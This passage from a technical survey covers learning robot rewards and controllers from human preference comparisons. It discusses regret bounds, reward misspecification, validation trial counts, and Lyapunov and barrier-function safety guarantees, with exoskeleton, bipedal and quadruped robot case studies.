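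Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested a learned model with real users in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Their algorithm learns a simulator from recordings of earlier drives in a car-racing game. A user then drives for a few minutes in this simulator, where accidents do no damage, and compares clips from those drives. MPC uses the learned reward and simulator to control the car. Letting the user produce the clips took much less computation than having an algorithm search for informative ones.

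Users could also give a reason for each choice, such as that the other car had driven onto the grass. With one kind of safety reason there are five possible labels, which raises the maximum information per query from one bit to about 2.3. The researchers suggest training the reward model to predict the user's choice with 75% probability for an ordinary preference and 100% when the rejected clip is unsafe. At c = 1, the first target corresponds to a utility gap of 1.1, while training toward the second keeps widening the gap. Using these reasons improved the aspects of safety that users named, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

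A model of the machine can also reduce the number of answers needed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained part of the reward network to encode each state and command as a list of numbers from which a simple formula can predict the encoding of the next state. This part learns from every recorded step, whether or not a person has judged it. Commands with similar outcomes should then get similar encodings, so an answer about one also helps to estimate the reward for the other.

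The researchers tried two versions. The matching version is trained only to make the predicted encoding resemble the real one, while the contrastive version is also trained to distinguish the real next state from other states. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well during training as one trained on the true reward.

| Simulated task | Answers | PEBBLE | Matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
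| Walking on two legs | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Walking on four legs | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | Failed | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | Failed | 0.65 |

Metcalf and colleagues report that 50 answers were as effective as 500 on the first three tasks. Their table shows this for the matching version on the four-legged task, and the best scores on the other two came close. They also report in the abstract that their method reached 83% of full performance on the four-legged task after 50 answers, but their detailed results give 65% for their method and 83% for a rival. The matching version failed at pressing a button because it can satisfy its training objective by giving every state the same encoding.

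The saving is consistent with the limit of one bit per answer, because the additional information came from the robot's recorded motion. The policy still practised in a simulator. Liu and colleagues reduced the practice needed for each new reward, whereas Metcalf and colleagues reduced the number of questions.

### When part of the state is hidden

A reward can depend on something the robot can't observe. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model of their feeding robot, the model gave more weight to a joint angle and two parts of the motor command, none of which affected the true reward.

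The robot can instead estimate what its sensors don't measure directly, such as whether the floor is slippery. It can keep a belief, say a 60% chance that the floor is slippery, and update it after each step using a model of the floor and sensors. If the model is wrong, the belief will be wrong too. A person may prefer slow steps because the floor is slippery, but if the robot's estimate is that the floor is dry, the algorithm may infer that they like slow steps everywhere.

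*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* follows this error from the model to the belief, from the belief to the features of each clip, and from there to the reward. If the model's mistakes add at most m to the belief error at each step, the expected error after t steps satisfies

$$\text{belief error} \le \frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,m, \qquad \alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi).$$

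The bound stays finite over time if α is below 1. The number κ_P measures mixing, or how quickly the effect of the system's earlier state fades. Applying the same command in two states gives two sets of probabilities for the next state, and κ_P is the smallest overlap between them for any two states and any command. For example, if one state leads to A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the other leads to A 40% and B 60%, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. κ_Φ is the same measure for sensor readings.

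With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the belief error never exceeds 2m. With κ_P = 0.5, α is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer holds. This is a serious restriction for robots. If a precise arm receives the same command from two different starting positions, the distributions over its final position barely overlap, so κ_P is close to zero and α is about 1 or more, whatever the sensors. The paper acknowledges that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic systems. The belief may still be accurate when the condition fails, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

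The error in the reward then has a bound with three terms:

$$\text{reward error} \lesssim \frac{A}{\sqrt N}+\frac{B\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}}+C\sqrt{\zeta}.$$

N is the number of answers, ε is a bound on the average belief error, and ζ is a small constant in the analysis that handles directions in which the clips barely differ. With the paper's choice of ζ, the last two terms shrink in proportion to the square root of ε. Collecting four times as many answers halves only the first term. To halve the other two, the engineer has to cut the belief error to about a quarter, which takes a better model of the machine or its sensors.

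The bound is more useful for deciding what to improve than for calculating how many questions to ask. A and B contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible difference in return between two clips, and a difference of 10 makes this factor about 22,000. The theorem also compares beliefs along the same recorded actions and observations, so it doesn't cover a robot that acts on a wrong belief and ends up in a situation that isn't in the recordings.

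### When trials can replace the model

An engineer can do without a model of the machine if there are few settings, failures do little harm and trials on the hardware are quick. For example, a single joint on a workbench might have three gains with ten possible values each. That makes 1,000 combinations, so choosing one takes about ten bits of information. A movement takes a second or two, and an overshoot damages nothing if the joint is light and has room to swing. A person can compare movements until they find one they like, without learning the joint's friction or natural frequency. Tucker's group has also used preferences to tune controller gains on AMBER and on Cassie, another two-legged robot, though both controllers already used models of the robots.

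The approach becomes impractical when any of these conditions fails. Six joints with three gains each give the engineer 18 gains to set. Choosing among ten values for each takes about 60 bits of information, and fifty answers can't supply that much even if all of them are correct. If a bad setting could injure a wearer or break one of the robot's legs, the engineer needs some way to rule it out before the trial. If the friction in the joint changes, an engineer who relied on comparisons has to start testing again.

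## Guarantees of performance: theorems and tests

An engineer who has trained a controller from fifty human answers wants to know how far it falls short of the best possible one. A theorem can bound this gap before anyone answers a question, for every task and person that meet its assumptions. A test measures how well the finished controller performs with particular people on a particular task. The theorems generally require far more answers than people give, and a convincing test often requires more trials than researchers run.

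### Regret that grows with the square root of time

Most of the theorems concern cumulative regret. In each round, the algorithm picks two policies, the robot carries out both, and a person compares the movements. If s(π) is the average utility of policy π, and π* is the best policy, the regret after T rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s(\pi^*)-\frac{s(\pi_t^1)+s(\pi_t^2)}{2}\right).$$

An algorithm that never improved would have regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. A typical theorem shows that regret grows only in proportion to √T. Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 400 then doubles the total regret, so the average regret per round halves.

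*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such guarantee. Its algorithm draws two samples of the machine's dynamics and the person's reward from its current probability distribution over them, then computes the best policy for each sample, and the person compares the results. With S states and A actions, the regret over T time steps eventually grows like S√(2AT log A). The proof holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound the regret over the first fifty answers. It also assumes that the probability of choosing the better option rises linearly with the utility gap, so someone who picks the better option 75% of the time at a gap of 1 would never make a mistake at a gap of 2.

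Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, proved a bound for any number of rounds, using the usual S-shaped curve. They assume that a movement's utility is a weighted sum of d known features. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the weights from the answers so far, along with a region that very probably contains the true ones.
2. Discard every policy that some other policy clearly beats, given that region.
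3. From the remaining policies, show the pair whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most.

With high probability, the second step never removes the best policy. As the region shrinks, it excludes poor policies, so both of the policies shown get better.

If the algorithm has to learn the machine's dynamics as well, the regret in an episode of H steps satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

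$$R_T\lesssim \underbrace{\kappa d\sqrt{T}}_{\text{learning the preferences}}+\underbrace{H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAdHT}+HS\sqrt{AdHT}}_{\text{learning the machine}} .$$

The constant κ measures how flat the choice curve can get. With four features and κ = 150, the first part is 600√T. For a small robot with three sensor readings of ten values each (1,000 states), ten possible commands and 100 steps per episode, the second part is about 8,300,000√T. The smaller expression in the paper's abstract still gives about 23,000√T. If the engineer already has an exact analytical model of the machine, the second part disappears, so in these theorems such a model helps much more than a better way of asking questions.

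Better algorithms can reduce these terms only so far. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, measured regret by how often a person would prefer the best policy to the one in use. They proved that for any algorithm there is a task on which the regret after K episodes is at least proportional to

$$d_P\sqrt{K}+d_T\sqrt{K},$$

where d_T is the number of features in the preferences and d_P is the number of unknown parameters in the machine. Their own algorithm matches this except for logarithms and an extra factor of √H on the machine's term, which is 10 for an episode of 100 steps. Chen and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis could remove the extra factor. They also describe the algorithm as computationally inefficient, so it shows what is possible with unlimited computing time. The √K growth and the cost of learning the machine would remain even then.

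### How a flat choice curve slows learning

The constant κ is one divided by the slope of the choice curve at its flattest permitted point. For the usual formula with c = 1, it is

$$\kappa = 2+e^{g}+e^{-g},$$

where g is the largest utility gap that two movements can have.

| Largest gap | Chance of choosing the better movement | Slope of the curve | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 5 |
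| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Where the curve is flat, a change in utility hardly alters the answers. A person makes one mistake in about 150 answers at a gap of 5 and one in about 400 at a gap of 6, so an algorithm would need hundreds of answers to tell these gaps apart. It needs far fewer to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, because the share of answers favoring the better movement rises from 50% to 73%.

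κ grows very quickly with the length of a movement. If the rewards of two movements can differ by 0.1 at every step, the gap can reach 5 after 50 steps and 10 after 100, so doubling the length raises κ from 150 to 22,000. In practice, the gaps between candidate policies shrink as the policies improve, and the answers become more informative, but the theorems still use the widest gap that any two movements could have.

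### Fifty answers beside the bound

A more recent result depends less on κ. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search over pairs of policies, which is computationally intractable, with random exploration. Their algorithm draws a reward at random from around the current estimate and trains a policy on it. The person then compares one of its movements with one from the previous policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

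$$R_T\lesssim\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}.$$

With κ = 150 and four features, this is 98√T, compared with 600√T for the known-dynamics bound of Pacchiano and colleagues.

Exoskeleton wearers typically gave 20 to 50 answers in the trials described earlier. After 50 rounds, the new bound on regret is 693. But if no two movements differ by more than 5, regret can't exceed 5 per round, or 250 after 50 rounds, even if the algorithm learns nothing. The new bound is tighter than this trivial limit only after 384 rounds. That calculation leaves out the bound's logarithms. With them included, at 95% confidence, it takes about 2.7 million rounds, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1.

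A wearer may care more about the setting they take home than about the total loss. For this case, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues have a second version of the algorithm that explores without trying to keep the trials pleasant. It needs about κd³/ε² rounds to find a policy within ε of the best. Before constants and logarithms, that is 9,600 rounds at ε = 1, a loss that a person would notice in 73% of comparisons, and 38,400 at ε = 0.5.

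These are worst-case figures, and the exoskeleton searches did much better. After a few dozen answers, most wearers preferred their tuned settings to random ones. The theorems do not explain that success, but they show how the work may grow. In this bound, the number of rounds quadruples when the permitted loss is halved and grows eightfold when the number of features doubles.

An algorithm can also reduce the number of answers it needs by choosing its questions. Another variant by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collects a batch of movement pairs and asks only about those that should reveal the most about the weights. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, where a program acted as the judge, this variant performed best of the three they tried and used far fewer answers. It also lets several people label a batch at the same time. However, the researchers cite a proof that, in the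 worst case, achieving √T regret still requires a number of answers proportional to T.

Existing recordings can give the search a better start. The algorithm in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) begins with stored comparisons from a judge who may be inconsistent or misinformed about the true reward. It then collects new comparisons and returns one final policy. A general lemma bounds the final loss in terms of the stored data's reliability.

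The lemma needs a lot of new data to be useful. For example, suppose a task has 10 states, two actions and 10 steps that each earn between 0 and 1, and the stored data already give a policy within 0.5 of the best with 99.9% probability. After 50 new comparisons, the lemma limits the loss to about 5 with 85% confidence, which is ten times the original 0.5. The bound takes about 7,000 comparisons to fall to 0.5. The policy may improve much sooner, but the lemma can't be used to prove that it has.

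### What the theorems assume

**Known features.** Most of these theorems assume that the algorithm has the right list of features and must learn only the weights. An engineer has to write that list. If a wearer dislikes motor noise and the list omits it, the search may settle on a loud setting. If this omission causes a loss of 0.2 per round, the total loss reaches 200 after 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, rather than √T.

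**Fixed preferences.** Like the tuning methods, the theorems assume that the person's utilities never change. At 45 seconds per comparison, 50 answers take about 38 minutes, so a new exoskeleton wearer may still be adapting throughout the search. An algorithm that needs thousands of rounds would continue after the wearer had adapted, but the early answers would then be out of date.

Free exploration is the most damaging assumption for a physical robot. The proof by Novoseller and colleagues relies on the algorithm trying every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that make the robot fall. In the regret formula, a fall is a large loss that later good rounds can dilute, but a robot with a broken leg cannot carry out those rounds. Researchers can allow unlimited falls in simulation, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator's dynamics. Limiting exploration for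 safety requires different mathematics.

The algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also assumes that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given. In the basic version, it has to do this in every round while the person waits.

**A correct choice model.** The theorems so far assume that people answer exactly as the formula predicts. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* relaxes this for M judges who all compare the same pairs. Each judge's choice probabilities may deviate from the true ones by a total of at most ω over K episodes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, the regret with known dynamics is at most

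$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega .$$

The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid either term. With 400 episodes and four judges, the first term is 10. If the judges' total bias, ω, is 5, the sum is 15, and using 100 judges instead of four lowers it to 7. If every judge is off by 0.1 in every episode, ω is 40, and the same increase in judges lowers the sum only from 50 to 42.

To get this result, the algorithm has to give less weight to episodes in which its estimates were uncertain. An algorithm that pools all the answers and ignores the bias can suffer regret of order ω√K on some tasks, which is 100 instead of 15 when the bias is 5. The engineer also has to supply an upper limit on ω, and the guarantee may fail if the true bias exceeds it. Extra judges do not speed up learning of the robot's dynamics, because a hundred opinions about one movement still come from a single run.

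### Low error in training, high regret afterwards

Many robot projects don't explore in this way. They fit a reward to a fixed set of recordings, check how well it predicts held-out answers, and then train a policy on it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, shows that a reward can have low error on the training distribution and still lead to high regret once a policy has optimised it. The spoon that ended up behind the patient's head was an experimental example of this.

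A robot with three possible actions is enough to show the mechanism.

| Action | Share of recordings | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Stand still | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Dive forward | 0.1% | −10 | 2 |

The learned reward for a dive is off by 12, but dives are so rare in the recordings that the average error is only 0.012. A test on random pairs of single actions would hardly reveal the mistake, since only about one pair in 500 includes a dive. But a policy trained on the learned reward will dive every time and earn −10 per step instead of 1, a regret of 11 per step.

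To see where the regret comes from, let J be the average reward per step under the true reward and Ĵ the average under the learned one. If π̂ is the policy that is best under the learned reward, its regret is

$$\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy beats π̂ under the learned reward. The other two are errors in the learned reward, averaged over what each policy does rather than over the recordings. Let C(π) be the largest ratio between how often policy π takes an action and how often that action occurs in the recordings. Then

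$$\text{regret}\le\big(C(\pi^*)+C(\hat\pi)\big)\times\text{average error in the recordings}.$$

The diving policy has a C of 1,000 because it always does something that occurs in one of every thousand recorded steps. For walking, C is about 1.7. The bound is therefore about 12, close to the actual regret of 11.

A more accurate reward would prevent this failure. The dive looks better than walking only if its reward is wrong by more than 11, which at this share of dives means an average error above 0.011. But if only one recorded step in 100,000 were a dive, an average error just above 0.00011 could cause the same failure. However small the average error, some set of recordings will contain too few dives for that error to rule out the failure. Test accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which behaviours the recordings cover.

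### Which recordings are enough

The bound above has a term for π̂, whose behaviour is unknown until training finishes. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) avoids this term by making the algorithm pessimistic. To evaluate a policy, the algorithm searches for the reward and value estimates that fit the data but rate the policy lowest relative to the recorded behaviour. It then shifts the policy towards actions that look good even under these estimates.

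In the example, the recordings contain so few dives that a reward of −10 and a reward of 2 fit the answers almost equally well. The pessimistic algorithm uses the low value and avoids the dive. It can't lower its estimate for walking in the same way, because the recordings contain plenty of walking. The data therefore only need to cover the best policy, so the relevant quantity is C(π*), calculated here for each state-action pair at every step.

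If each step earns between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the number of recorded trajectories needed to get within ε of the best return is about

$$n\approx\frac{H^4\,C(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. This formula is for trajectories that each carry one noisy score for the whole return. Ren and Xie prove that comparisons lead to the same dependence on H and C, with additional factors that depend on the choice curve. For 10 steps, C = 2 and ε = 1, the formula gives 20,000 trajectories, and for 20 steps it gives 320,000.

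The H⁴ factor comes partly from scoring whole trajectories. With such scores, it is unavoidable even when the machine is perfectly predictable and the recordings cover the best policy well. When every step has its own reward label, the corresponding lower bound is H³, which is 100 times smaller for a movement of 100 steps.

The guarantee for comparisons depends on four further conditions. The true reward must be among the candidates the algorithm considers, and the functions it uses to estimate future returns must be flexible enough to represent those returns. People must answer according to the assumed choice formula, and the objective must be a sum of rewards for individual steps.

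Many robot tasks violate the last condition because one mistake makes the whole attempt fail. For example, an assembly job might have 20 steps with two options at each, and the only label might record whether the whole job succeeded. Ren and Xie prove that in such tasks with H steps, the learner may need at least 2^(H−2) recorded attempts to get within 1/8 of the best success rate, or 262,144 attempts for 20 steps. This holds even if each step's correct option appears in about half the recordings, because a robot choosing at random gets all 20 steps right only once in about a million attempts. Comparing two failed attempts would presumably help only if the judge gave credit for partial progress.

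These conditions suggest comparing the new policy's behaviour with the recordings before trusting a learned reward. If the policy spends much of its time in states that rarely appear in the recordings, test accuracy is no evidence that the reward is right about those states. Someone should then watch the new behaviour and label it.

### Bounds from the answers already given

An engineer can also estimate the loss from the actual answers rather than from a worst case, using a Gaussian process or any other method that keeps a probability distribution over rewards. The engineer draws many rewards from the distribution and calculates the chosen policy's regret under each. The 95th percentile of these regrets is an upper bound on the regret with 95% probability, given the model.

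The exoskeleton wearer's comparison of settings A and B is an easy case. After one answer for A, the estimated gap in A's favour is 0.68, with a variance of 1.38. B is much better in some draws, so the 95% bound on the regret of choosing A is 1.25. The bound falls to 0.71 after two answers for A and to zero after five. This calculation is much less demanding than the theorems because it uses the answers the wearer actually gave and there are only two settings to choose between.

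The calculation takes more work for a policy. Finding the regret under a sampled reward requires the best policy for that reward, which in principle means a separate training run for every sample. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the engineer can avoid these runs by measuring the average features of each policy in a library once, in a simulator or on the robot, and then scoring the whole library under every sampled reward. This bounds how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one in the library.

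Such a bound is only as reliable as the model it is based on. For the wearer who judges a ten-minute walk by its first minute, the bound on the regret of choosing A would fall to zero, although B is better by 7. The distribution must also include the alternative rewards that matter. If none of the sampled rewards penalised a spoon behind the patient's head, the bound would not account for that danger.

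### A driver's test for robots

Another approach is to test the finished robot. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for a kind of "driver's test" that a person could give any robot to check, with as few questions as possible, whether it acts on that person's values.

A few well-chosen questions can be enough to check that a robot will choose as its owner would, if its decisions follow a simple rule. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a patch of mud or take a detour, and the detours in its area are 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres long. Its owner would accept a detour of up to 4 metres but not one of 8. If the robot weighs mud against distance consistently, it is enough to ask whether it would accept 4 metres and whether it would refuse 8, because a robot that accepts 4 metres will also accept 1 and 2. The same two answers cover any number of other places with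 the same kind of mud, as long as every detour there is at most 4 metres or at least 8. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify a robot across an infinite set of environments.

The example depends on knowing that the robot makes consistent trade-offs. A neural network policy might accept a 4-metre detour and refuse a 2-metre one, because nothing in its structure prevents this. As *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) points out, exact verification means sampling the policy in every possible state, which is often impossible for tasks such as driving. Even a robot with six joints, each with ten possible angles and ten speeds, has a trillion states, and checking one per second would take more than 30,000 years. Brown and colleagues therefore also study approximate tests, including some for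 a simulated driving task with continuous actions.

### How many trials a validation test needs

The most direct test is to run the finished controller and count how often it succeeds, or how often people prefer it to an alternative. This requires no choice formula or learned reward. It also avoids the coverage problem, because the data come from the policy being tested rather than from earlier policies.

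The drawback of testing is that it takes many trials. In the exoskeleton trial by Tucker and colleagues, four of the six users chose the algorithm's gait in all four comparisons. Someone choosing at random would do that one time in 16. If all six had chosen at random, there would be a 32% chance of at least one such result, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of four or more. The trial is therefore good evidence that the method works for some people, but weak evidence that it worked for any particular wearer.

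Four wins in four comparisons are weak evidence that a wearer prefers the gait. If the wearer's true rate of preferring it is p, the probability of four straight wins is p⁴, which falls below 5% only when p is less than 0.47. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a wearer who prefers the gait slightly less than half the time.

The same calculation shows how long a streak has to be. To show that a rate is above 90% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs the smallest n for which

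$$0.9^{\,n}\le 0.05 .$$

Since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, this takes 29 straight successes.

| Rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Time at 45 seconds per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 4 minutes |
| Above 90% | 29 | 22 minutes |
| Above 99% | 299 | 3.7 hours |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 37 hours |

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds more than 90% of the time takes 29 trials if none fail and 46 if one does. Many robot experiments run far fewer. Torne and colleagues tested each of their policies 20 times per task, and even 20 successes would only show a success rate above 86% at that confidence level.

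A good controller can also fail a strict test. One that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of 29 straight successes, so an engineer who expects a rate of about 95% should plan a longer test that allows some failures. If the engineer instead retunes after each failure and restarts the count, the controller is more likely to pass by luck. A controller with a true success rate of exactly 90% passes the 29-trial test about 5% of the time, but has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The engineer should set the number of trials in advance and use fresh trials after any change.

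The count also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Twenty-nine short treadmill walks by one rested volunteer are evidence only about that person under those conditions. To learn how the controller will suit new wearers, the engineer has to recruit 29 people, because 29 more comparisons from the same person would not show how much people differ.

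## Guarantees of stability and safety

Testing a controller shows how it behaves in conditions like those tested. Control engineers need a proof to cover untested situations. To prove stability, they usually look for a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity introduced earlier. To prove safety, they use a control barrier function, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it.

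### What the two inequalities contain

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, state both conditions for a machine that moves in discrete steps. Let f(x, u) be the state that follows state x when the machine carries out command u, and let π(x) be the command that the controller gives in state x. Around the target, a Lyapunov function V must satisfy

$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)-V(x)\le 0 .$$

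The machine then stays near its target. If V also falls by a definite amount at every step taken away from the target, the machine returns to it. A barrier function h must satisfy

$$h\big(f(x,u)\big)-h(x)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

This means h can decrease by at most a fraction α of its value in one step. If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, so the machine never leaves the safe set.

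The model of the earlier cart predicts that a command u will move it by u metres. If x is the cart's distance from the target and the controller always covers half of that distance, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step, and the cart converges on the target. If there is also a wall d metres ahead, we can set h = d. Moving u metres towards the wall leaves d − u metres, so the barrier condition becomes u ≤ αd. With α = 0.5 and the wall 0.8 metres away, the cart may advance by up to 0.4 metres in one step.

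Both inequalities contain f, the machine's response to a command. Suppose the cart moves three times as far as the model predicts. When it tries to move halfway to the target, it overshoots, but its distance from the target still halves at every step. The same error makes it crash when it tries to move halfway to the wall. Comparisons don't supply f, so someone has to provide a model of the machine or at least a bound on the model's error.

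A bound on the prediction error can be enough to guarantee safety. If the cart can move up to 0.1 metres further than predicted, the engineer can tighten the rule to u ≤ αd − 0.1, and the cart will never hit the wall. But at α = 0.5, the tightened rule prevents the cart from advancing once it is within 0.2 metres of the wall, so it might never reach an object 0.15 metres from the wall. The stability result also weakens, because with errors of up to 0.1 metres at every step, the cart ends up within about 0.2 metres of its target instead of settling on it.

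Engineers can also add the barrier condition to a finished controller as a safety filter. The filter checks each command from the controller and replaces any that would violate the inequality with the nearest one that wouldn't. The controller could be a neural network trained on human comparisons, because the proof doesn't depend on how the network learned. Schoellig and colleagues trained a policy with such a filter in a simulated pole-balancing task. The policy stayed within the limits on the cart's position and needed less training than an unfiltered policy to reach high returns. However, the filter requires a model of the machine, even though the learning algorithm doesn't.

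### AMBER and Cassie

Tuning a controller preserves its stability proof only if the proof covers every setting the tuning is allowed to choose. *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker et al., 2021) tuned controllers designed around a Lyapunov function, but the proof no longer covered the tuned versions.

They tuned 6 gains on AMBER, the two-legged robot from the earlier gait study, and 12 on Cassie, a more complex robot that walks in three dimensions. An operator watched each set of gains for about a minute, compared it with the previous set and labelled it "very bad", "neutral" or "very good". A version of LineCoSpar chose the next set.

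AMBER's search covered 8,000 combinations of gains and took 50 trials, or one hour. None of the first gains let the robot walk unassisted, and some made its motors chatter or made it trip. By the end, the search had found three sets of gains that the operator rated "very good", and all three produced stable walking. Cassie's grid had about 69 billion combinations. The team ran 100 trials over two hours, once with an expert and once with a newcomer. At first the operator had to keep bringing the robot back as it wandered. The walking improved noticeably, and the operator most liked the gains that the algorithm finally rated highest.

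An expert set the bounds on the gains, and those bounds may have been too high. All but one of the best gains reported for Cassie lie in the lowest fifth of their permitted ranges, and the other is below its stated minimum. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs fixed bounds.

The Lyapunov function in this work measures how far the joints are from their planned curves. If V with a dot is its rate of change, the errors shrink exponentially whenever the controller satisfies

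$$\dot V\le-\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,V ,$$

where γ is a positive number that depends on the gains, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the errors must shrink. An engineer can impose this as a constraint on every command. But sometimes no command within the motors' limits satisfies it, and the calculation then has no solution. The researchers therefore removed the constraint and added V̇ to the controller's cost, with a weight w.

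A single joint shows what this changes. Let e be the joint's error, V = e², and let the error change at the rate p + u, where p is the effect of a push and u is the command. Suppose the condition is V̇ ≤ −V. With e = 1 and p = 1.2, the constraint requires a command of −1.7 or lower. A motor that can only reach −1 cannot obey it. The relaxed controller minimises

$$(p+u)^2+2we\,(p+u)$$

within the motor's limits. It applies −1, and the error keeps growing. Without a push, the same controller gives V̇ = −2wV, which meets the original condition only if w is at least 0.5.

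The relaxed controller is more practical because it always produces a command, but the convergence theorem no longer applies to it. On AMBER, w was one of the six gains, so the operator's preferences influenced how strongly the controller enforced convergence. The evidence that the final gains are stable comes from trials in which both robots walked with them and withstood disturbances.

### A safety filter tuned by preferences

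In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used preferences to tune a safety filter. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, had to walk between obstacles that it located with its cameras. The filter treated the robot as a point that moves forwards or backwards along its heading and can turn. A separate walking controller converted the filtered speed commands into leg movements.

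The barrier function is

$$h=\text{distance to the obstacle}-r-\zeta\cos(\text{angle between heading and obstacle}),$$

where r is the combined radius of the robot and the obstacle. The last term makes h smaller when the robot is facing the obstacle. For a command v, the filter requires

$$\dot h(v)-\varphi\,\lVert g\rVert^2-a-b\,\lVert v\rVert\ \ge\ -\alpha h .$$

Here ḣ(v) is the predicted rate of change of h, and g measures how strongly commands affect h. The filter has four settings: α, φ, a and b. A larger α lets the robot approach the boundary faster. The setting φ adds a margin for disturbances, mainly the gap between the commanded and actual motion. The settings a and b add margins for errors in the estimated obstacle positions. The margin from a is constant, while the margin from b grows with the size of the command.

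If the robot walks straight at an obstacle with speed v, then h falls at the rate v and g has length 1, so the condition becomes (1 + b)v ≤ αh − φ − a. The robot has to stop when h reaches (φ + a)/α, which is 0.4 metres from the boundary when α = 2, φ = 0.5 and a = 0.3. It has to stop earlier if the margins are larger, and it can come closer if α is larger.

The theorem behind the filter assumes that the perception error never exceeds a fixed bound and that the walking controller keeps its tracking error below a bound δ. It also assumes that some command satisfies the inequality in every state. If a and b are above certain lower limits, the robot can then stay in a slightly enlarged safe set,

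$$h\ge-\frac{\delta^2}{4\alpha\varphi} .$$

Even with the theorem's guarantee, the robot may go some distance past the boundary. The real robot also had speed and turning-rate limits that the theorem does not include. When no command satisfied the filter, the researchers counted the event as unsafe and capped the robot's commands.

To find the lower limits for a and b, the researchers estimated how much a perception error could change each term of the inequality in the worst case. With the resulting margins, the simulated robot stayed safe but never got past the obstacles. They therefore used an algorithm, SA-LineCoSpar, to choose the settings from a person's feedback. In each iteration, the person watched the robot run with three new settings, said which they preferred and labelled each as "safe" or "unsafe". The algorithm assumes that a setting is safe if its utility is above zero, and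 it tries only settings whose estimated utility minus half a standard deviation is positive. By the algorithm's estimate, such a setting can have up to a 31% chance of being unsafe.

Cosner and colleagues accept this risk because they treat an unsafe setting as undesirable rather than catastrophic. They argue that the filter still gives some protection as long as its four settings are all positive. They ran 30 iterations in simulation, shifting the measured obstacle positions by 0.1 metres to imitate perception errors. They then ran 7 iterations in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, stopping each time when the user was satisfied.

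| Settings | α | φ | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margins | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | Safe in simulation, but no progress |
| Preferred after simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | Passed between the obstacles |
| Preferred after laboratory trials | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Passed between the obstacles |
| Preferred after outdoor trials | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | Satisfied the user on grass |

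The search in simulation involved only minor safety violations, but the preferred settings worked by relaxing the bounds in the proof. The search capped b at 0.05, well below the worst-case value, so no setting it could propose met both of the theorem's estimated limits. A larger a can partly make up for a smaller b when the commands are bounded, but nobody proved that it did here. After the laboratory trials, the preferred b was zero, which left none of the margin that b provides.

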